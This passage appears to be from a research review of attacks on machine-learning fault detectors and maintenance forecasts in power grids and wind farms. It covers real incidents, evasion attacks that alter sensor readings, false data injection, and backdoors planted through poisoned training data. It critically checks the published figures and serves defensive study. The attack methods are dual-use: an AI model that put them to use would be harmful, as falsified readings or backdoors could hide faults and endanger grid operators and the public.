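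The Slovak security company ESET looked mainly at the malware and the attackers' methods, and attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a different group with a long record of sabotage in Ukraine. Dragos, a US industrial security company that helped respond to the incident, attributed it with moderate confidence in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska also saw similarities to Sandworm's earlier malware but considered them too weak and general to determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

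On 13 July 2026 the UK and the EU's member states attributed the attack to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. According to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, the UK identified Centre 16 with the group names that CERT Polska had used. The EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* accuses Centre 16 of sabotage against Polish infrastructure "including combined heating and power plants", although the public knew of an attack on only one such plant at the time. Neither government statement gives technical evidence, so outsiders can't check how the governments weighed the case for Sandworm. CERT Polska's August report did not attribute the attack on the second plant.

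Whoever was responsible, Dragos's explanation of why these sites make good targets still holds. There are many of them, they need remote links to function, and their thin margins leave little money for security. Many are too small for the rules that apply to large power stations. Owners also tend to set up their sites alike, so an attack that works at one may work at the next. Standard configurations let one fault model serve many sites, and a weakness in that model would presumably be shared across them.

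### Falsified readings and missing ones

The best-known case of falsified readings is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and came to light in 2010. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems who analysed the code, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the centrifuges. The plant's protection logic and its operators' screens received the replayed values. Stuxnet involved no learned model, but even a good fault detector on the same feed would have received readings that looked normal. Real sensor readings are noisy and never repeat perfectly, so a check for exact repetition could reveal such a loop.

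Attackers can also cut off the readings. In February 2022, an attack on a satellite network used by Ukraine's military had the side effect of disconnecting wind turbines in Germany. The manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 turbines. EnterpriseAM (2023) says this shut them down completely, which is doubtful because Enercon said at the time that they kept running in automatic mode. S&P Global reported that a NATO official cited the incident as a warning about the risks of renewable energy.

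A missing reading is easier to handle than a false one, because the operator knows it is missing. But a fault model that depends on a remote feed stops working when the feed does, and a fault that begins during the outage may go unnoticed until someone visits the turbine. After the attack in Poland, owners had to run their sites by hand for weeks.

In 2026, a cyberattack took a British power plant offline for four days, and investigators suspect Iranian hackers (Zeljka Zorz, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*, 2026). In Chile, a 103 MW solar plant and its battery were still disconnected from the grid in November 2026, nearly three months after a cyberattack (*Chilean PV plant hit by cyberattack remains disconnected*, 2026).

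### Has anyone attacked a learned fault detector?

None of the accounts of these incidents describes an attack on a learned fault detector. The attackers in Poland destroyed equipment and data, and the 2022 attack cut a communications link. Stuxnet falsified readings, but those readings went to conventional control and protection systems. These few well-known cases don't come from a systematic search of incident records, so they can't rule out that a learned fault detector has been attacked.

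In a staged test on 18 June 2025, the Dutch research organisation TNO attacked one of its own wind turbines at a test site in Lelystad and tried to hide the attack with fake sensor data. TNO (2025) reported that detection algorithms from TNO and the software company Jungle AI caught it. Jungle AI had developed its algorithms for maintenance and performance monitoring, and the project combined their analysis of sensor data with monitoring of network traffic. The result suggests that a maintenance model can help expose false data as well as be misled by it. However, this was a single demonstration, the defenders knew an attack was coming, and the announcement gives no recall or false-alarm rate.

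Real cases might stay hidden. According to the Dutch government's threat assessment, some cyberattacks on Dutch organisations remain undetected. The second Polish plant shows how this can happen, even though the attackers there had stopped a turbine. If someone tricked a maintenance model into reporting a worn bearing as healthy, the only visible result would be a broken bearing, which could look like one of the faults that models miss anyway. To find the cause, an investigator would need to have kept the original readings and think to compare them with what the model received.

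It is also quite possible that nobody has tried such an attack. Few learned models can yet disconnect equipment, and an attacker who already controls a substation has quicker ways to cause damage than deceiving software that only advises a maintenance planner. The Polish attackers wanted destruction on a particular morning, so a missed forecast about a gearbox would not have helped them. Stuxnet's makers wanted damage that looked accidental, so false readings were worth a great deal of effort. An attacker with similar aims has the most reason to target a fault model and would also leave the least evidence.

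## Can altered readings make a running model misreport a grid fault?

Altered readings can make a model misreport a grid fault in simulation, often easily. Since 2018, researchers have made learned classifiers mislabel short circuits, voltage disturbances and losses of generation by altering the measurements fed to them, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice on a plot. These evasion attacks targeted laboratory models, none of them in service at a utility.

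It is much less clear how often such an attack would hide a fault, because the possible errors depend on the model's labels. A detector that chooses between "normal" and "fault" can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. A model that receives only faults and identifies their type or zone can err only by reporting the wrong type or zone. Many studies publish a single accuracy figure that combines these errors, although a control room would respond differently to each.

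### Short circuits on a 13-bus feeder

The most direct test of models that identify a fault's type and location comes from *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids*, a paper that Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) at the Polytechnic University of Bari wrote for a 2022 workshop. They simulated short circuits on the IEEE 13-bus feeder, a standard test network, after adding a wind turbine and solar panels. They divided the feeder into four zones and applied 11 types of short circuit in each, from a single phase touching the ground to all three phases at once. They repeated every case with 22 values of fault resistance, the resistance in the path of the fault current, and recorded voltages at four locations, giving 4 × 11 × 22 × 4 = 3,872 samples.

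Each simulation lasted 22 milliseconds, with the fault present for 10 of them. Software reduced the recordings to 48 summary numbers, such as the energy and maximum of the signal, which were the input to a small neural network. Ardito and colleagues trained the network separately to identify the fault's zone, its type, and both together.

The white-box attack assumed full knowledge of the model, which few real intruders would have, and altered the 48 summary numbers rather than the voltages. The study therefore doesn't show that any real voltage waveform would produce the altered numbers.

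The last two columns below give the accuracy under whichever of three attack methods lowered it most, with the same limit on the size of the changes.

| Task | Possible labels | Random guessing | Unaltered data | Attack forcing any error | Attack forcing a chosen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | 4 | 25% | 71% | 16% | 27% |
| Type | 11 | 9% | 46% | 5% | 10% |
| Zone and type | 44 | 2% | 45% | 3% | 5% |

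Random noise of the same size did far less harm on all three tasks, as expected from the geometry of these models. Every sample in the dataset contains a fault and there is no "normal" label, so all the errors are wrong labels, and the study can't show whether an attacker could make the model miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

The model also got the fault type wrong more than half the time before any attack, which is too often for a utility to send out crews based on its output. Part of the reason may be that its only inputs were voltages.

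Ardito and colleagues conclude that the attacks reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. This is true relative to the original accuracy, since the most damaging attack removed 78% of it for the fault zone, 88% for the fault type and 93% for both together. In percentage points, though, the zone model lost the most, at 55 points, compared with 40 for the type model and 42 for the joint model. It is also odd that the joint model's accuracy on unaltered data was only 0.26 points below the type model's, because the joint model also had to identify the zone, which the separate zone model got wrong 29% of the time.

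### Figures that disagree

Other numbers in the paper conflict. Ardito and colleagues first give 0.05 as the accuracy on fault type after the most damaging any-error attack. A few lines later they give 0.21 for that attack and 0.05 for its chosen-error version. The second statement is probably a slip, because their percentages elsewhere only work out if 0.05 belongs to the any-error attack.

Those percentages also need care because Ardito and colleagues divided the lost accuracy by the accuracy that remained after the attack, not by the original accuracy. This is how they report a "degradation" of 1,408%, although accuracy can't fall by more than 100%. For the zone task, their method gives (0.713 − 0.160) ÷ 0.160, or about 345%, while the usual calculation gives 78%. They also rank one attack method above another that did more damage on every task in their results.

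The size of the dataset is also uncertain. The total of 3,872 counts each of the four measuring locations as a separate sample, but the paper also describes stacking the signals from all four into one input. That would leave 968 samples, only 22 for each combination of zone and type. An input of 48 numbers fits separate samples better. If the samples were separate, the model had to work out the zone from a recording made at one unspecified location, which might explain some of its poor accuracy. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers split the samples between training and testing. These questions also affect FaultGuard, a later defence that reuses the dataset.

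These slips don't undermine the main result, because the fall in accuracy is far too large for them to explain. The comparisons between tasks and between attack methods deserve much less weight. *Smart Electrical grids Under the Lens of Adversarial Attacks* (Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, repeats the same figures and slips, so the two papers count as one experiment.

### Any error or a chosen one

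An attacker may be satisfied with any mistake or may want a particular one. Let *f* be the model, *x* the true readings, *y* the correct label and *δ* a change of limited size. An attack that forces any error succeeds when

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*

and an attack that forces a chosen error succeeds only when

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

where *t* is a wrong label that the attacker picked beforehand. Researchers call these untargeted and targeted attacks. Every successful chosen error is also an error of some kind, but most errors are not the chosen one, so the second goal is harder to reach.

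Nazary and colleagues give an example in which the attacker chooses the model's error. A fault occurs in zone 2, but the attacker alters the readings so that the model outputs zone 3, and the utility sends its crews there. The attacker would pick the zone that wastes the most time, while an attack that forced any error might send the crews close to the fault by chance. Nazary notes in a doctoral thesis that a wrong fault type or location could prolong the recovery. Ardito and colleagues call the signal from zone 3 a false positive, which is fair for zone 3 alone. For the whole feeder it is a wrong label, because the operator still knows that there is a fault.

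The Bari experiments don't measure how often an attacker can make the model report a chosen wrong label. They score both chosen-error and any-error attacks by lost accuracy, so a chosen-error attack that aimed for zone 3 and got zone 4 counts as much as one that got zone 3. The right measure would be the share of faults to which the model gave the attacker's label. The published figures show only that chosen-error attacks usually reduced accuracy less. With one method, the zone model's accuracy was 63% under a chosen-error attack and 28% under an any-error attack.

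The distinction also matters for missed faults. If a model has several labels, including "normal", hiding a fault is a chosen error with *t* = "normal". An attack can change nearly every label in a study and still provide very little evidence that it would hide a fault.

### Earlier attacks on power-quality classifiers

Researchers tried attacks on models that monitor power quality before anyone attacked fault classifiers. Power quality is how closely the voltage keeps to its proper level and shape. In *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, Chen, Tan and Deka (2018) built a small neural network that classified voltage signals as normal, sags (short drops in voltage), impulses or distortion. It classified 97.5% of the test signals correctly.

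In this grey-box attack, the attacker did not know the network but trained a stand-in model on data of the same kind. The altered signals still looked like impulses and distortion to a technician, but the network classified them as normal. These missed disturbances are the closest result in the early work to a missed fault.

It is hard to tell how often the attack succeeded. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues write that it made the network misclassify over 70% of the altered signals. In their results, they write that the network could still classify 67.5% of them at one of the stronger settings, which would mean it got only about a third wrong. They may have meant that 67.5% were wrong. The over-70% figure has spread, and Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) repeat it without comment in *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*.

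Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, ran a much larger test, with 255,000 signals generated from mathematical models and 17 classes. A white-box attacker who tailored a change to each signal reduced the accuracy of their network from 98.46% to 2.09%. (Ten training runs had averaged only 92%, with almost no spread, so the network they attacked was unusually good for reasons they don't explain.)

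In the published results, only one of the 16 kinds of disturbance was relabelled "normal" more often than chance would predict, and only under the tailored attack. Most errors were therefore one disturbance mistaken for another, or false alarms in which a normal signal received a disturbance label. When the attacker added the same change to every signal, signals from all the other classes, including normal ones, tended to be labelled "notch", meaning brief cuts in the waveform. An operator who suddenly saw many notches would probably suspect the monitoring system fairly soon.

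Tian and colleagues then tested an attacker who had no knowledge of the network and at most a fifth of the training data. The success rate of changes tailored to individual signals fell to between 3.5% and 5.3%. The all-purpose change still worked on 73% to 76% of signals, about as well as with full knowledge.

According to the review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), even a grey-box or black-box attacker has to know what the input signals mean and how they are arranged, which is difficult because different grid-event classifiers may use different signals.

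### Faults among other grid events

Some models must distinguish faults from ordinary grid events. Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, simulated 1,344 events on a nine-bus network, including 576 faults, 576 lines being switched on and 192 capacitor banks being switched on. A neural network classified events with 99.5% accuracy from voltages at three locations. The attacker trained a substitute model on records of 150 past events and used it to alter the voltages. The original network misclassified up to 76% of the altered events. Niazazari and Livani call this a black-box attack, but under this report's definitions it is grey-box because the attacker has records from the same grid.

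They counted any wrong class as a success, without separating missed faults (faults labelled as routine switching) from false alarms (switching labelled as a fault). Switching events made up 57% of the data. If the altered events had the same mix, fooling the network on every switching event would account for only 57 points of the 76% success rate. At least 19% of the altered events must therefore have been missed faults, which is about 44% of all the faults. The real share could be much higher.

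The attack succeeded much more often when more past events were available for the substitute model and when the attacker could change readings at more locations. Two other versions of the attack fooled the network less than 5% of the time.

In a larger test, Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, simulated 750 losses of generation and 750 losses of load on a synthetic 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid. They trained two classifiers, one using logistic regression and the other boosted trees, on data from 95 phasor measurement units. When a white-box attacker falsified the readings from two or three of these units, the AUC-ROC of both classifiers fell close to 0.

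A score near 0 means that the classifiers almost always mistook each event for the other. These errors could be harmful because the two events need opposite responses. A grid is short of power after losing generation and has too much after losing load. An operator could still notice the mistake, because the grid's frequency falls after a loss of generation and rises after a loss of load.

A grey-box attacker, who had other data from the same network and had to guess the type of classifier, was noticeably less effective. The boosted trees were more robust than logistic regression. For logistic regression, controlling more units did not always make the attack more effective, probably because changes designed to fool one classifier sometimes pushed the other towards the right answer.

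### What has come out since 2025

False readings from the far end of a power line can cause a false alarm by tripping a line differential relay, the kind of protection that tripped by accident and started Chile's 2025 blackout. Researchers have recently proposed learned models that check whether a disagreement between readings from the two ends comes from a real fault or from false data.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays* (2025) tested whether an attacker could defeat that check. The attacker altered the far-end readings so that the relay would trip unnecessarily and the model would classify the cause as a genuine fault. This worked more than 99.7% of the time on some models. Abdelsamie, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) presented the work to power engineers at a conference, with results for several types of neural network. Their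 method uses a model's internals to compute the changes, so the attacker needs either white-box knowledge of the model or a good copy of it.

In *HKD-ACPA* (November 2026), Ren, Gao and colleagues report missed detections and false alarms separately, which few studies do. They simulated an attack on three learned models that together identify deliberately disconnected or damaged lines in part of a grid. The attacker damages lines, blocks the measurements from that area and falsifies some from neighbouring substations. The attacker knows the local grid and has seen past outputs of the models, but knows nothing about how they work and can't query them.

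| Network and data | Damaged lines missed | Intact lines reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 30-bus, no falsified readings | 30% | 5% |
| 30-bus, random falsification | 29% | 18% |
| 30-bus, deliberate falsification | 44% | 50% |
| 118-bus, no falsified readings | 25% | 30% |
| 118-bus, random falsification | 26% | 35% |
| 118-bus, deliberate falsification | 33% | 42% |

The attack caused both false alarms and missed damage, but on the smaller network it was much better at causing false alarms. The models already performed poorly without falsified readings, partly because the attacker had blocked the measurements from the damaged area.

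Ren and colleagues also ran several simpler attacks for comparison. On the 118-bus network, one of these raised false alarms from 30% to 61% but cut the share of damaged lines that the models missed from 25% to 12%. The F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.68, so the attack worked by that measure, but the score alone would not show that the models had become better at finding damaged lines.

Ordinary equipment trouble can do comparable harm without an attacker. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, found that losing the data from one phase reduced fault classification performance by about 13%, and that losing the current measurements increased fault location error by more than 150%. An intruder could cause the same losses just by cutting off the data.

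In their August 2026 framework, Oelhaf and colleagues added noise and sensor errors to simulated faults. Under severe noise, the fault-type score of a boosted-tree model fell from 0.74 to 0.27, while a small neural network stayed above 0.95 under every disturbance they tried. They concluded that a model's results on clean data don't predict how robust it is. None of these disturbances was designed to mislead the models, so the neural network might still fail under attack.

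Evasion studies of fault models for transformers and solar plants are hard to find, and there may be none. Results for power lines can't be assumed to apply to this equipment. A short circuit on a line gives an attacker a few milliseconds of signal to alter, whereas a transformer fault can develop over months, and the attacker would have to keep the false readings plausible throughout.

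## What happens to maintenance forecasts when sensor data are falsified?

Falsified sensor data make maintenance forecasts less accurate, and the size of the effect depends on the model and on how the attacker chooses the false values. In the most detailed test on records from a real wind turbine, false wind speeds cut a neural network's accuracy from 94% to 80% but left a tree-based model at 96%. The attacker in that test altered the readings by a fixed rule that was not tailored to either model. Some earlier studies designed false readings to mislead a particular model and increased its errors several times over, but their data came from simulated aircraft engines.

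### Eleven months of records from one turbine

Tusher and colleagues used public records from a 3 MW turbine in southern Ireland, covering May 2014 to April 2015. The turbine's SCADA system stored 65 quantities every ten minutes, and a separate log listed its alarms. They kept the 14 quantities most closely related to faults, including wind speed, six temperatures, and measures of generator speed, power and blade angle.

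Three models learned to use these quantities to forecast whether the turbine would be in a fault state 30 minutes later. Two, a random forest and a set of boosted trees, consist of decision trees. The third, which Tusher and colleagues rebuilt from another group's study, was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

The researchers labeled a record as a coming fault if the turbine was faulty three records later. When a fault lasts ten hours, 60 records get this label, and in 57 of them the fault has already begun. The researchers don't mention removing such records, so a model could score well mostly by detecting faults already under way, which is useful but isn't early warning.

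Tusher and colleagues simulated an attacker who could change wind-speed data on its way to the models, and altered 40% of the test records. They inflated the values in short runs of records, in isolated records or in a mixture of both, at three strengths, and repeated each test ten times. They describe the target as the wind-speed sensor, although their formulas multiply all the readings. The table gives accuracy at the greatest strength, with and without the defences they tried.

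| Model and defence | No tampering | Short runs | Isolated records | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no defence | 94.3% | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.4% |
| LSTM with autoencoder | 90.1% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 94.3% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Boosted trees, no defence | 99.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Boosted trees, adversarial training | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
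| Random forest, no defence | 99.3% | 93.1% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Random forest, adversarial training | 99.3% | 99.2% | 92.9% | 93.2% |

These averages include the 60% of records that were unaltered. If the LSTM was as accurate as usual on those, it was right on only about 59% of the altered ones. That isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing, since the test data were split evenly between faults and normal operation. The same calculation gives about 83% for the random forest and 92% for the boosted trees. If an attacker falsified every reading for a day, accuracy would presumably be closer to these figures than to the ones in the table.

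Tusher and colleagues attribute the boosted trees' resilience to the way the algorithm builds them, but the trees may simply have relied less on wind speed than the LSTM did. The attacks falsified only wind speed. Falsifying a temperature instead would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### An attacker who ignored the model

The study used a simple form of false data injection that required no knowledge of the models. Tusher and colleagues changed the wind speed by the same rule for every model and did not search for the values that would do the most damage. They say they did not aim to develop new attacks, and they leave adversarial attacks, which are calculated to mislead a particular model, to future work.

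The results therefore show how the models cope with crude tampering, and a capable attacker could probably do more damage. The 96% for the boosted trees is especially easy to overrate, because tampering by a fixed rule hits the trees' vulnerable cut-offs only by chance.

Crudely falsified readings can also contradict those from other sensors. A turbine that appears to be in strong wind but produces little power looks faulty, and the researchers list a mismatch between wind and power as a warning sign. Inflated wind speeds are therefore likely to cause false alarms more often than missed faults.

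### Did recall fall by 28%?

The abstract of the turbine study reports that the attacks cut accuracy by up to 15% and recall by 28%. The accuracy figure matches the tables, but the recall figure doesn't. The LSTM had the largest fall in recall, from 0.938 to 0.802, which is about 14% in both absolute and relative terms.

There is a further problem with the recall figures. Tusher and colleagues define recall in the usual way, as the share of real faults that a model catches. Under attack, though, the LSTM's recall never differs from its accuracy by more than 0.0006, and the other two models mostly follow the same pattern. When half the test records are faults,

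accuracy = (share of faults caught + share of normal records recognised) ÷ 2

so accuracy equals recall only if the attack harms both shares equally. That could happen once, but it is unlikely to happen in nearly every test. A likelier explanation is that the software averaged the recall for faults with the recall for normal records, which is a common option and gives the accuracy again when the two groups are the same size. The figures without tampering don't follow this pattern (the boosted trees have an accuracy of 0.990 and a recall of 0.9996), so the "before" and "after" figures may measure different things.

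If so, the published tables don't show how many faults the tampering hid. On evenly split data, an accuracy of 0.802 could mean a true recall anywhere from 60% to 100%. The LSTM could have missed four faults in ten and raised no false alarms, or caught every fault and reported 40% of normal records as faults. The headline fall of 28% would put recall at about two-thirds, which is within that range, so it may come from a calculation that the researchers did not publish. Until they clear this up, the accuracy figures are safer to quote.

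### What balancing did to the results

Only 1.1% of the records in Tusher and colleagues' data were faults, so they balanced the data by creating artificial fault records, each generated between two similar real ones. This is a standard way to help a model learn a rare class. It is usually applied only to the training data, but the paper describes a single balanced dataset and no separate unbalanced test set.

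If the test data were balanced too, about 89 of every 90 faults in them were artificial, since eleven months of records at ten-minute intervals gives about 48,000 records, of which roughly 530 would be real faults. An artificial test record may also lie between two real ones in the training data, which makes it easier to classify than a fault unlike those the model was trained on. Both effects would inflate the scores of all three models, probably the trees' most, since they scored almost perfectly.

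Balancing also hides false alarms. The published figures imply that, without tampering, the random forest reported about 1.2% of normal records as faults, the boosted trees 2.0% and the LSTM 5.2%. At the turbine's real fault rate, only about 48%, 35% and 17% of their alarms, respectively, would be genuine. This is because normal records far outnumber faults, as in the earlier example of a year of turbine alarms. Even without an attack, the boosted trees would raise about three false alarms a day.

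### Two defences and what they cost

The first defence was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress readings and rebuild them. Tusher and colleagues trained it on untampered data and passed its rebuilt readings to the LSTM, hoping this would remove the falsified part. Under the strongest tampering, this raised the LSTM's accuracy from about 80% to 89%. Without tampering, however, it lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 90.1%, which means about 75% more errors.

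If every error counts equally, this defence reduces total error only when the turbine spends more than about a third of its time under an attack as strong as the one tested. Few operators would accept that trade-off, although an error that an attacker has timed to hide a fault may do far more harm than an ordinary one. Some of the lost accuracy may be inherent in the method, because a developing fault, like an attack, makes readings depart from their usual pattern, and an autoencoder may smooth away both effects. Some maintenance systems depend on that departure to track faults. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance*, a 2026 review, describes estimating a bearing's wear from how badly an autoencoder reconstructs its readings.

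The second defence was adversarial training, which means training a model on altered inputs with correct labels. It restored almost all of the LSTM's lost accuracy, raising it from 80% to 94%, without measurably reducing accuracy on untampered data. It protected the trees against short runs of false readings but made almost no difference against the other two patterns. The boosted trees scored 96.2% on isolated false readings before the extra training and 96.1% after it. Tusher and colleagues conclude that these trees kept an accuracy above 98.9% even under severe attack, but in their table that is true at full attack strength only for the short runs. They don't explain why training on isolated false readings failed to help against them.

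Another test replaced the fixed rule with random additions to the wind speed, a pattern the training had not included. Both tree models stayed above 98% and the LSTM above 90%. This is encouraging, but the results include no comparable figure for the undefended models, so it's hard to know how much the training helped.

### Remaining useful life

The turbine models gave yes-or-no outputs, but many maintenance systems estimate remaining useful life, the time left before a machine fails or can no longer do its job. Planners use the estimate to decide when to order spares and to replace parts according to their condition instead of on a fixed schedule.

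Suppose a wind-farm operator needs eight weeks to obtain a gearbox bearing and book a crane, and the current bearing has ten weeks left. With an accurate forecast, the operator orders the replacement now. If falsified readings raise the forecast to 25 weeks, the operator delays the order and the bearing fails in service, as it would after a missed fault, perhaps damaging the gearbox. If they lower it to two weeks, the effect is the same as a false alarm, and the operator stops a healthy turbine, pays extra for an urgent crane and scraps a part with two months of use left.

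The size of the error matters less than its direction and timing. In this example, overestimating by one week changes nothing, but overestimating by three weeks or more can leave too little time to get the part. Researchers usually report the root mean square error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors more weight but ignores whether the forecast was too long or too short.

### Simulated jet engines, 2019 to 2023

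Research on how falsified sensor data affect maintenance forecasts began with aircraft engines, because NASA had published a convenient set of simulated engine data. Each simulated engine has 21 sensors and runs until it fails, so its true remaining life is known at every moment. Gas turbines in power stations work on similar principles, but these studies didn't test them, or transformers or wind turbines.

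Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, falsified 3 of the 21 sensors late in each engine's life. As in the turbine study, the attacker did not need to know the model. Of the three neural networks tested, the most resilient one's typical error rose from 5 hours to 44, and the most fragile one's rose from 7.5 hours to 139. For one engine, the forecast of remaining life jumped to around 200 hours when the true figure was little more than 100 and falling, so a maintenance engineer might have concluded that the engine needed no work.

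Twenty hours of tampering distorted the forecasts for more than 45 hours, because the models use a long window of past readings, which still included the false ones after the tampering stopped. An operator who stops an attack on such a model would still have to distrust its forecasts for a while or remove the false readings from its history.

A jump like that is also a sign that something is wrong, because remaining life shouldn't rise unless somebody has repaired the machine. Mode and colleagues expect that the most extreme forecasts would make staff suspect a fault in the engine or the software. A believable false forecast is more dangerous, and one appeared in the next study.

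In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) simulated an attacker who knew everything about the model and used that knowledge to calculate which way to nudge each sensor reading. The more damaging of two methods raised the typical error to about four to four and a half times its normal value. (The paper reports these as percentage increases, such as 394%, but the figures are the new error as a share of the old one.) For one engine, one network's forecast stayed almost flat for more than 100 hours before it began to fall, so the engine seemed healthy while it was wearing out.

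*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, used stronger versions of the attack and raised the typical error from 6–8 hours to 41–45 hours. In the paper's examples, the attacks raised the forecast for one engine from 125 hours to as much as 250 and lowered the forecast for another from 132 hours to as little as 70.

They also tested an attacker who had the sensor data but not the model, a grey-box attack that the paper calls black-box. This attacker designed the false readings using a stand-in network. With the best stand-in, the target model's typical error was 40.1 hours, compared with 40.6 when the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. Other stand-ins worked less well, but keeping a model secret evidently offers little protection if an intruder can obtain similar data.

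These studies don't show that tailoring makes tampering worse. The untailored changes of 2019 caused larger errors than the tailored ones that followed, but the errors aren't comparable because the studies measured the size of the changes on different scales and altered different sensors for different lengths of time.

In *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning*, Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker who knew the whole model and could aim for a longer forecast, a shorter one, or simply a wrong one. Forecasts were easier to lengthen than to shorten. At the greatest attack strength tested, the average error rose from 13 hours to 75 when the attacker aimed for a longer forecast and to 58 when the attacker aimed for a shorter one. If that holds for other equipment, it is bad news, because forecasts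 that are too long leave failing machines in service.

A simpler model predicted whether an engine was within 15 hours of failure. Falsified sensor data cut its accuracy from 94.6% to 2.2%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Defending the engine forecasts

Kundu and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the extra forecast error caused by tampering from between 5 and 31 hours to about an hour at most, while the error on untampered data rose by only 2% to 4%. The "54X" improvement in robustness that the paper reports, however, compares only the extra error before and after training, in the most favourable case. The total error in that case fell by a factor of between three and four, which is still very good. The paper also claims an elevenfold advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which seems to come from subtracting one ratio from another (54 minus 43). In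 that case the two methods' forecast errors differed by about ten minutes.

Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023), in *DODEM*, found that adversarial training made forecasts significantly worse on untampered data. They therefore kept two models and used an anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs, to send suspicious readings to the adversarially trained model and everything else to the ordinary one. Averaged over tests in which the attacker altered 1% to 20% of the data, this cut the typical error by 21% to 49% compared with an undefended model.

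The arrangement can work only as well as its detector, which did worse when false readings were rare and when the engines operated under more varied conditions. On one dataset, the detector's score fell from 98% when a fifth of the data were false to 78% when a hundredth were. The score gives more weight to catching false readings than to avoiding false alarms. A careful intruder would probably falsify few readings, and real power equipment works under conditions at least as varied as those of the simulated engines.

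Zhou and colleagues built a system that deletes some of the readings at random, rebuilds them with an autoencoder, makes a forecast, and repeats this ten times. If the model's known weakness is overestimating, the system averages only the lowest five forecasts. One version, combined with training on noisy data, cut the average error under the strongest upward attack from 75 hours to 36. On untampered data the error rose from 13 hours to 21, a much larger increase than Kundu and colleagues saw.

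Under the same upward attack, training on noisy data alone increased the average error to 128 hours, from 75 hours for the model without any defence.

Across these studies, the increase in error on untampered data ranges from nothing measurable to more than 50%. Only the turbine study found no measurable increase, and its test data probably made the models look better than they are. It is unclear whether this result would hold on real, unbalanced records, but testing it would not take much work.

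### Newer work on energy equipment

Tusher and colleagues knew of no study of cyberattacks on wind-turbine fault forecasts before theirs, and little has followed it. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that coordinates a wind farm's turbines to produce more power. In the worst case, false readings initially reduced the farm's power by 39% compared with an ordinary operating strategy. After the controller had trained in turns with an opponent that learned to falsify its readings, the worst case was a 7.9% gain. The controller doesn't forecast failures, so the study is evidence about falsified wind-farm data but not about maintenance forecasts.

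The newest work on maintenance itself, *ConfGuard* (2026), returns to NASA's jet-engine data to test a safeguard for AI agents that read a forecast and then arrange the repair themselves. It reports no known earlier study that followed a falsified forecast through such an agent to the resulting maintenance decision. Similarly, the engine studies measure how wrong a forecast becomes and describe what a human planner might do with it, but none of them gave a planner the false forecast.

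## What can an attacker do by tampering with the training data?

Poisoning, or tampering with training data, can make a fault model less accurate overall, which a routine test will usually reveal. It can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when a reading contains the attacker's pattern and leaves its accuracy on other readings almost unchanged. In two published studies, researchers planted backdoors in models that detect or locate grid faults. Both studies used simulations and assumed the attacker had a great deal of access.

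### Where the training data come from

As machines age and technicians replace sensors, the readings drift away from those a maintenance model was trained on. Operators usually correct for this by retraining the model on recent data from the historian. False readings that nobody noticed when they arrived can therefore become training data months later.

Training labels come from people and from other software. Whoever labels a turbine as faulty on a particular day usually relies on an alarm log, a relay record or a technician's work order, and these records can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. When intruders stopped a steam turbine at the smaller Polish heat and power plant in December 2025, the staff blamed a contractor. A model trained on their records before investigators found the real cause would have learned the wrong cause. CISA asks operators to guard against both deliberate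 and accidental poisoning.

CISA's guidance describes a fictional company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The model needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, and the company has to protect the combined data and log every access or change. The only risk the guidance lists from a wrong forecast is that the company replaces equipment too early. A poisoned model could also classify a failing generator as healthy, which would normally cost far more.

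Because fault examples are scarce, and a newly installed turbine has no history, a utility may buy data or a finished model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, warns that a compromised model can also affect any model built on it. The detector in the newer of the two backdoor studies, for example, used a ready-made text model from OpenAI. Nothing suggests a problem with that component, but a utility that bought such a detector would have no practical way to check the data used to train it.

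### A worse model or a hidden flaw

The crudest way to poison training data is to change its labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested this on public datasets of small images, such as handwritten digits. With a fifth of the digit labels wrong, logistic regression lost about seven percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest never lost more than 0.75 points. The sizes of these losses may not carry over from images to waveforms, but the damage did appear in ordinary test scores.

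A utility would detect the damage from tampered training data only if its test data were clean. If the test records came from the same tampered store, the model's wrong answers would match the wrong labels.

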